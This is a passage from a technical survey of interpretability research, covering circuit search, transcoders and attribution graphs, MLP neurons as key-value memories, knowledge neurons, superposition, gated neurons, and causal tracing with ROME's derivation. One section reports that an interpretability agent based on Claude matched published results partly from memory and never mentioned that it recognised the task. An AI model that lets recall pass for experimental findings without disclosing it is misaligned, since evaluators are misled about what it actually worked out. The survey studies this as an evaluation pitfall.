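ACDC found a smaller circuit than the policy for nine of the ten behaviours in the full comparison. The policy's circuits may be larger partly because it overshot the target score, since its name-completion circuit scored 0.96 and ACDC's scored 0.90. ACDC needed 3,401 to 19,940 runs of the model per behaviour, and the policy needed about 2,500. But training the policy took around 600,000 runs, and adapting it to each new behaviour took another 40,000. Khadka claims only that a search procedure can carry over to new behaviours, not that it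 saves computation.

Some behaviours may have no small circuit at this level of description. ACDC did not find a faithful circuit for recalling capitals at any threshold Khadka tried. Khadka left out induction because a faithful circuit required a candidate set of about 16,000 edges, half the graph.

### Asking a language model to explain the parts

After a search finds a circuit's components, someone has to work out what each one does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave this job to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent received the components of a known circuit, examined their attention patterns and outputs, and designed its own patching experiments. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with those in six published analyses, and the agent appeared competitive with the human researchers.

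Then Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the name-completion circuit without giving it any experimental results. Claude listed the heads by layer and number, correctly naming the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and the four induction heads. The only wrong entries were heads 1.4 and 2.2, which it listed as duplicate-token heads. A system that can recall the circuit this well can match the published paper without learning anything from its experiments. The problem is hard to notice because Claude did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the paper's.

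The researchers tested how much the experiments mattered by mixing the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70 per cent of the results were shuffled, so memory alone does not account for the scores. Accuracy barely changed when fewer were shuffled, where Claude may have relied on memory or recognised the pattern despite the noise.

Published findings can also be wrong. An earlier analysis of Pythia 160M labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head, but across 150 ordinary passages, the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time.

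Haklay and colleagues propose a test that does not use published explanations. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They exchange the QK circuits and the OV circuits separately and define the distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ as:

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

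Each JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions before and after the exchange. In a good grouping, heads are close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. For name completion, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average.

A model that reproduced the published groups would still do well on this test, but its score would depend on how the heads behave rather than on agreement with a paper. The test also checks only which heads belong together, so a system could group them correctly and still describe their function wrongly. The researchers call the test a proof of concept.

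### Circuits made of features

A head that does one thing on a narrow set of prompts often does other things on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found this repeatedly in heads examined on ordinary text. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that heads and neurons are poor units for a circuit because they are hard to interpret, and built circuits from learned features instead.

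One way to obtain such features is a transcoder. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes it as a wider MLP that learns to imitate one of the model's own MLPs with few active neurons. These neurons are the features. For an input $x$, the transcoder computes activations $a(x)$ and an output $\mathrm{TC}(x)$:

$$a(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(xW_{enc}+b_{enc}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=a(x)W_{dec}+b_{dec}$$

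ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduces the imitation error plus a penalty on activity:

$$L=\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i(x)$$

Ignoring layer normalisation, the direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to the input of a later feature $j$ at the same position is then a simple product:

$$a_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

Feature $i$ writes to the residual stream along the vector $d_i$, and feature $j$ reads from it along $e_j$. The dot product of these vectors is a fixed virtual weight, so only the activation $a_i(x)$ changes from prompt to prompt. With a virtual weight of 0.5, an activation of 4 contributes 2 to feature $j$'s input, and an inactive feature contributes nothing. A sparse autoencoder cannot separate the weight from the activation because it rewrites the MLP's output but leaves the MLP's nonlinear step in place.

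In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used such contributions to draw attribution graphs, which trace a single prediction back through the active features to the prompt. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to the output of every MLP from there on. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes two ways to put these transcoders into a model. A full replacement uses their output in place of every MLP's. A local replacement also adds back the imitation error for the prompt under study:

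$$\text{MLP output}=\mathrm{TC}(x)+\text{error}(x)$$

The local version's error term supplies whatever part of an MLP's output the features miss, so this version reproduces the original model's output however poor the features are. Only the full version tests how much the features explain. When Anthropic replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the new model's top next token matched the original's in about half of cases.

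According to Neuronpedia, several groups have since reimplemented the method, and Goodfire applied it to the greater-than task in GPT-2. The graphs generally make sense, but some parts are uninterpretable and others are missing.

These transcoders replace only the MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that extends them to attention, and demonstrates it on Qwen3-1.7B. In November 2026 nuppal tried to replace GPT-2 completely with three types of transcoder, one for the queries and keys, one for the values and one for the MLPs. The first type represents each token with about 10 to 20 active features, with more in later layers, and uses them to rebuild every head's attention scores. In a complete replacement, each transcoder takes the output of earlier transcoders as input, so errors can build up from layer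 to layer. Attention can also magnify these errors because the softmax exponentiates the scores. If one rebuilt score is too high by 1, that position's weight relative to the others is about 2.7 times what it should be.

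## MLP layers and their neurons

Researchers train transcoders partly because they doubt that a model's own neurons can be understood individually. Earlier researchers were more optimistic and treated each neuron as an entry in a memory. One study linked facts such as the capital of Ireland to a handful of neurons in BERT.

### An MLP layer as a memory

Write $\hat{x}$ for the normalised vector that enters an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Let $k_i$ be column $i$ of $W_{in}$ and $v_i$ row $i$ of $W_{out}$, each with 768 numbers. The layer's output is then a sum with one term per neuron:

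$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{3072}\mathrm{GELU}(\hat{x}\cdot k_i+b_i)\,v_i+b_{out}$$

The more closely the input matches $k_i$, the more of $v_i$ the neuron adds to the residual stream. Suppose $\hat{x}=(1,2,0)$ and two neurons have $k_1=(1,1,0)$ and $k_2=(0,-1,1)$. Without biases, the dot products are 3 and −2, which GELU turns into 3.00 and −0.05. The first neuron therefore adds about three times $v_1$, and the second adds almost none of $v_2$.

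Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, called $k_i$ a key and $v_i$ a value. The terms come from neural memories, an earlier design that compares an input with stored keys and returns a weighted sum of the stored values. In that design the weights sum to 1, while any number of an MLP's neurons can be strongly active at once. An attention head's keys and values are something else, because the head computes them from the text, whereas an MLP's are fixed parameters. (In papers that write vectors as columns, the keys are the rows of the first matrix and the values are the columns of the second.)

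To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. They ran the model on every prefix of every training sentence and kept the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, and 3.6 on average. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the prefixes fitted some pattern.

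One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Layers 1 to 9 mostly matched surface patterns such as a shared last word, while later layers mostly matched topics.

The annotations show that a neuron's strongest activations are far from random, but a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes to count, and the students never saw the weaker activations. A neuron with several patterns could also have several functions. For example, a neuron in layer 5 responded to prefixes ending in "press", including ones about pressing a button, and also to text about news coverage.

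Geva and colleagues interpreted the values by multiplying them by the output embeddings, as the logit lens does with the residual stream. They checked whether each value's top token matched the next word in the text that most activated its key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random guess. The top token for one value in layer 15 was "each", which was the next word after 68 per cent of the 50 prefixes that most activated its key, such as "when bees and wasps resemble".

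However, a layer usually combines several entries. Between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer were active on a typical input. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its values. When an MLP changed the model's top prediction, the new prediction was usually a token that neither the MLP nor the earlier layers had ranked first.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

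Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind particular facts. They gave BERT-base prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is", followed by a mask, and scored every neuron at the masked position. If neuron $i$ has activation $\bar{w}_i$, and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when that activation is set to $w$, the score is:

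$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=\bar{w}_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha$$

They approximated the integral by averaging the gradient over 20 steps. Only one activation varies in this formula, so the integral equals $P(\bar{w}_i)-P(0)$, and the score is the fall in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero.

High-scoring neurons might respond to the wording of a prompt instead of the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore wrote each fact in about nine ways on average and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of the wordings. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, most of them in BERT's top layers. The researchers adjusted their cut-off for each relation until the average lay between 2 and 5, so the small number is not a finding, though readers often take it as one.

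The interventions are better evidence. Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. A fall of 29 per cent would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, so most of the answer's probability came from other parts of the model.

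The neurons were also fairly specific. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09. Among web sentences that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, those that called Dublin the capital strongly activated the neurons for that fact, while those that only recommended a visit hardly activated them at all. Dai and colleagues could make BERT predict a chosen wrong answer for 34.4 per cent of facts by changing the neurons' output vectors.

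In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Suppressing such neurons shifted the probabilities but seldom changed which word BERT ranked higher. They concluded that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and that these patterns do not constitute knowledge.

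The grammar result shows that the method can find a few important neurons for any predictable word, so finding some for "Dublin" is not special evidence that the model stores a fact. Whether a pattern linking Ireland to Dublin counts as "knowledge" is partly a matter of definition, and measuring neurons can't settle it.

### A different account from GPT-2's last layer

*Darkness Visible*, published in April 2026, argues that such neurons in GPT-2 small route information instead of storing it. The study covers the last MLP and names 27 of its 3,072 neurons. Five fire together and push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and". Ten others mostly suppress wrong candidates. Seven tend to be active when the text is easy to predict, and when at least five of these agree, the MLP on average makes the prediction slightly worse.

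The study scored this layer's neurons with Dai and colleagues' method on 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt were among the 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. A neuron that stored a specific fact, such as the capital of France, should not also score highly for an unrelated one, such as the chemical symbol for gold.

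Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, while ablating attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. According to the study, attention delivers the fact to the last layer, and the MLP then strengthens or weakens it.

The rise of 8 points is puzzling because, by Dai and colleagues' formula, a neuron has a positive score only if zeroing it alone lowers the probability of the right answer. Either the neurons have a very different effect when removed together, or the top 20 included neurons with large negative scores, in which case the test would not have isolated the neurons that support the fact.

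The comparison with BERT is also loose. Dai and colleagues found almost no overlap between the neurons for unrelated facts, the opposite of the pattern in GPT-2, and they filtered their neurons by comparing several wordings of each fact. *Darkness Visible* leaves open whether BERT's neurons store facts. It also accepts earlier evidence that MLPs in the middle layers of other models promote the right answer, and it finds no similar set of routing neurons in GPT-2's first eleven layers. Its result is therefore a reason to doubt that the last MLP of GPT-2 small stores facts, but it provides little evidence about other MLPs.

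The term "routing" is somewhat too strong even for this layer. Zeroing the neuron that best indicates the layer's mode changes the model's perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent, so the neuron reflects the routing but does not control it.

### Why neurons lost favour

In 2023, OpenAI researchers tried to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL automatically. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description. It then used the description alone to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and a score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Only about 5,200 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400), or 1.7 per cent, counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

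A high score did not guarantee a good explanation. A reassessment by Huang and colleagues, cited by Niu and colleagues, found that the most confident descriptions had high error rates and that interventions based on them had little or no effect.

Many neurons also seemed to have several unrelated triggers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only a few neurons at a time. They found a monosemantic neuron, meaning one with a single clear trigger, that responded to French text. They also found a polysemantic neuron that responded to six unrelated phrases.

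Gurnee and colleagues later studied GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points, correlating the activations of every pair of neurons from different models over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning that each of the other models had a neuron that consistently fired on the same inputs. Most of these had a clear interpretation. Some responded to a particular letter or position in the text, and others changed the model's confidence or switched off an attention head.

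The other neurons may still have coherent functions, because a pairwise comparison misses a function that one neuron performs in one model and three neurons share in another. But the small share of matches did suggest that individual neurons were mostly accidents of training.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Each feature $f$ gets a direction $d_f$ in the space of neuron activations, and the layer's activation vector is a weighted sum:

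$$h\approx\sum_f s_f\,d_f$$

Here $s_f$ is the strength of the feature in the current text, and there are more directions than neurons. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1=(1,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If only the first feature is present, the dot products of $h$ with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer exactly. If the first two features are both present, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each feature looks half as strong as it is. Overlap causes little error if features rarely occur together, which is true of most topics and phrases. But a researcher who looks at one coordinate of $h$ sees a mixture of all three features.

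Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes, the simplest of which is a rotation. If two neurons represent two features along the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, each neuron responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It works like a transcoder, except that it rebuilds the same vector $h$ that it reads:

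$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(hW_{enc}+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{h}=aW_{dec}+b_{dec}$$

The same penalty on activity keeps most features at zero. The formula for $\hat{h}$ has the same form as an MLP's second step, so the model's own neurons are the obvious baseline for the features. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared the two in five models in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. For GPT-2, one of the five, they used publicly available autoencoders trained on the outputs of its MLPs.

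The table gives results for the middle layers of two larger models. The last three columns show how well a classifier could detect properties such as sentiment from features or neurons.

| Model | Variance the autoencoder rebuilds | Autoencoder features | Model's own neurons | Neurons of an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.798 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.837 |

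The autoencoders were only slightly better, and they lost 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the original activations. In a separate manual check, Ye and colleagues found features that represented concepts about as easily among the neurons as in the autoencoders. But the neurons of an untrained model scored nearly as well on the classification test, so a high score is weak evidence of what the trained model has learned.

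Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features had no close counterpart among the original neurons. They suspect that the transcoder creates features that the original model lacks. But superposition would produce the same result, since transcoders are meant to find features that no single neuron represents.

### Gated neurons

Most newer models use a different kind of MLP, in which each neuron has two input vectors. In the common version, SwiGLU, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. Leaving out biases, one neuron adds the following to the residual stream:

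$$\text{GPT-2:}\quad \mathrm{GELU}(\hat{x}\cdot k_i)\,v_i \qquad\qquad \text{SwiGLU:}\quad \mathrm{Swish}(\hat{x}\cdot g_i)\,(\hat{x}\cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

The function $\mathrm{Swish}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$ has nearly the same shape as GELU. A GPT-2 neuron's activation never falls below about −0.17, so the neuron can add a lot of $v_i$ but can hardly subtract any. The factor $\hat{x}\cdot u_i$ has no such limit. For a gate value of 3 or −3 and a second factor of 4 or −4, the four combinations give:

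| Gate, $\hat{x}\cdot g_i$ | Second factor, $\hat{x}\cdot u_i$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 11.4 |
| 3 | −4 | −11.4 |
| −3 | 4 | −0.57 |
| −3 | −4 | 0.57 |

A gated neuron can therefore push the prediction towards some words in one context and away from them in another, so Cammarata separately counts positive and negative activations, which he calls poles.

Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector corresponds to the word "again". In 68 per cent of cases, its gate is positive and its second factor is negative, so it lowers the score of "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next word is usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "later". The neuron's activations are easiest to interpret when both factors are negative, often after "once", where "again" is a likely next word. A tool that records only the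 largest activations would miss these cases because the product of the two negative factors is positive but small.

Small negative values can matter even without a second factor. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) studied a group of neurons that give very different values to similar inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, they doubled perplexity by setting only the negative inputs to the Swish function to zero in 2 per cent of the neurons. Changing 1 per cent caused large drops on tests of grammar. Pythia, whose neurons use the same formula as GPT-2's, also has neurons of this kind, including one that gives "for" and "the" different negative values. Researchers who ignore a GPT-2 neuron's negative values may miss part of its function.

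### The 2026 dispute

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. Their method traces circuits with gradients and doesn't require training a second network.

In October, Cammarata made a broader claim about Qwen3-32B. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He calls the audits behind these numbers preliminary and says the result depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

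He attributes much of the remaining variety to neurons starting with one function and adding related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final triggers might think they were unrelated.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant function, judging by which earlier parts of the network activated them and which later parts used their output.

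Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a vague description is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from one about cooking. The model could also write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions were less precise for weaker activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

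Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

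They also returned to Dai and colleagues' question and found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but that those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests that facts are spread across many neurons that can still be interpreted, which fits the finding that BERT kept 71 per cent of the answer's probability without its knowledge neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

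*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it had to keep about 20 times as many per token. The other model families without mixture-of-experts layers followed the same pattern.

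| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs almost as many neurons for a single token as GPT-2 XL has in total. Even if each of these neurons had a clear function, a full account of one prediction would be far too long to read.

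inneratom-ai also questions how representative the 92.2 per cent figure is. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons too, their model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before the neurons received them.

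These objections concern sparsity, but a model could use many neurons per token and still have interpretable ones. The reply therefore neither refutes nor confirms Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate. As its next step, inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the estimate.

### Better tools or different models?

The "John" neuron shows how much a neuron's description can depend on the method used to produce it. Its automated description, based on the text that activates it, does not mention "John". OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons also came from activating passages, so some neurons that scored badly in 2023 may have a simple effect on the output. Cammarata gives a similar example from Qwen3-32B, where a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool looked only at earlier words, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

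A model's architecture also affects how interpretable its neurons are. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an early image model, with ordinary improvements to its design but the same size and data, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 per cent. The closest comparison for language models is a small transformer from Korznikov and colleagues. Its neurons were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Both sets of descriptions came from the same tool, so the difference must come from the models.

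*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a 2022 activation function that multiplies each activation by its softmax weight, so that strong neurons suppress weak ones. This made more neurons line up with clear concepts, but the paper raises the possibility that other features may remain hidden in the suppressed activations, which the next layer normalisation enlarges again.

For GPT-2, the two explanations have not been separated. The 2026 measurements come from newer models with gated MLPs, most of them far larger than GPT-2 and trained on much more text. The two percentages also measure different things. OpenAI's 1.7 per cent is the share of whole neurons whose activations a description could predict, while Cammarata's 90 per cent is the share of poles that people and agents judged to have one main job. Ye and colleagues ran a modern benchmark on GPT-2, but it compares neurons with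 autoencoder features and does not count how many jobs a neuron has.

Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by auditing GPT-2 XL with the agents and output-reading methods of 2026, or by applying OpenAI's 2023 scoring to Qwen3-32B. The sparsity test would be even easier, since GPT-2 small has only 36,864 neurons to rank. Knowledge neurons also need to be checked in GPT-2's middle layers, using Dai and colleagues' full procedure with several wordings of each fact.

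## Locating a fact and rewriting it

Dai and colleagues looked for facts in small groups of BERT's neurons. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked at whole layers of GPT-2 XL. They measured which layers matter when the model recalls a fact, then changed the weights of one layer so that the model gave a false answer. The edits worked well, but later researchers found that such edits also work in layers where the measurements show little sign of the fact.

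### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues' method for finding the layers, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. Their example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with " Seattle". The method needs three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here those of "Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so the model loses much of the information about the landmark and usually gets the answer wrong.
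3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved vector, at one position and one layer.

If $o$ is the right answer, two differences in its probability summarise the result:

$$\text{total effect}=P_{\text{clean}}(o)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(o),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=P_{\text{restored}}(o)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Suppose the probability of " Seattle" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restoration run. The total effect is 0.8 and the indirect effect is 0.4, so restoring this one vector recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

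Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knows. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to about 8.5 per cent, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Two places in the network had large indirect effects. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is no surprise, because the model reads its prediction from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the residual stream there after layer 15 had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total. (The paper's appendix gives the restored probability at this layer as 15.0 per cent, which implies an effect of only about 6.5 points.)

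They then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect reached 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

In a further test, they restored an early residual stream vector but held the later MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. Restoring the early vector then no longer helped recover the answer, though restoring vectors from higher layers still did. Holding the attention layers to their corrupted outputs made no comparable difference. This is good evidence that the middle MLPs turn information about the subject into something the later layers need to produce the answer.

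The ten-layer windows make the peak look more precise than it is. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. With ten-layer windows, they found an early peak and a late one. When they tested layers individually, no MLP in either peak recovered more than about 3 per cent of the lost probability. They concluded that the late peak was the sum of many small, redundant contributions rather than a second place where the model looks up the fact.

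GPT-2 XL sometimes relied on an earlier part of the subject rather than its last token. It relied on "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric" to name the city of the company's headquarters, and on "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" to name the manufacturer.

Meng and colleagues proposed, based on the averages, that each middle MLP receives a representation of the subject and adds the subject's stored properties to it, and that attention later copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

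### Deriving the ROME update

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes only the second weight matrix of one MLP. In GPT-2 XL, they chose the MLP in layer 18. They treated the matrix, $W$, as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is the vector of all 6,400 neuron activations in the MLP, and a value is the MLP's output, a vector of 1,600 numbers. In the key-value view of Geva, Schuster and colleagues, each neuron instead has its own key and value. ROME's derivation writes vectors as columns, so $W$ is the transpose of $W_{out}$.

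Put the existing keys side by side in a matrix $K$ and their values in a matrix $V$. The derivation assumes that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit between them, which means that:

$$WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ must return a new value $v$ for the key $k$ and otherwise fit the old pairs as closely as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \tfrac12\lVert \hat WK-V\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat Wk=v$$

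This is a standard problem with a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives:

$$\hat WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k^{\top}$$

Write $C$ for $KK^{\top}$ and subtract the first equation from this one. The old values cancel:

$$(\hat W-W)\,C=\Lambda k^{\top},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$$

The condition $\hat Wk=v$ then fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is:

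$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

The change is a rank-one matrix, a column multiplied by a row. The column, $v-Wk$, is the wanted output minus the current one. The row determines how much of that difference each key adds to the output.

Because $V$ has dropped out, the update doesn't require knowing the old values. $C$ is the covariance of the keys, computed without subtracting their mean. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. The overall scale of $C$ cancels, so an average over the keys works as well as a sum.

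A small example shows what $C$ does. Suppose that

$$k=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v-Wk=\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $C^{-1}k=(4/3,\,-2/3)$. Dividing by $(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k=4/3$ gives the row $(1,\,-0.5)$. For any key, the layer's output changes by the key's dot product with this row, times $(2,4)$. If $C$ were the identity matrix, the row would be $(1,\,0)$.

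| Key | Change in output with $C$ | Change in output with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| (0.5, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) |

Both versions make the edit. With $C$, the key $(0.5, 1)$ keeps its old value, while with the identity it receives half of the change. Using $C$ minimises the mean squared disturbance across all keys, which for keys with this covariance is 25 per cent lower than with the identity. It does not protect every key, as the last row shows.

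Some later papers omit $C$ from the formula. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the update as $(v-Wk)k^{\top}/(k^{\top}k)$, which is the case where $C$ is the identity, and write that ROME has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts. This is true of their formula but not of the original, which has such a mechanism, although it doesn't guarantee that any single fact is preserved. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, leave $C$ out when they introduce the method and include it when they analyse its failures.

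### How to obtain the key and the value

To find $k$, Meng and colleagues ran the model on short texts that end with the subject and recorded the neuron activations at its last token. The activations depend on the preceding words, so they put randomly generated text in front of the subject and averaged the results:

$$k=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}k(x_j+s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject and $x_j$ is one of the $N$ random beginnings. Without these beginnings, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

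No text supplies $v$, because the model has never stored the false fact. Meng and colleagues found it by gradient descent. They replaced the MLP's output at the last subject token with a free vector $z$, kept all the weights fixed, and adjusted $z$ to minimise:

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\ln P_z(o^*\mid x_j+p)\;+\;\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big)$$

$P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ inserted. If the edit were meant to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, $p$ would be "The Space Needle is in downtown" and $o^*$ would be " Paris". The second term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises changes to the prediction after $p'$, "Space Needle is a", so that the model still identifies the landmark as a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps, and the whole edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

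The key therefore represents only the subject, and $v$ carries the relation and the new answer. This is consistent with the edits working in only one direction. Changing the model's answer to "The Space Needle is in" does not change its answer to a question about which landmark is in Seattle, so changing both takes two edits.

### The CounterFact test

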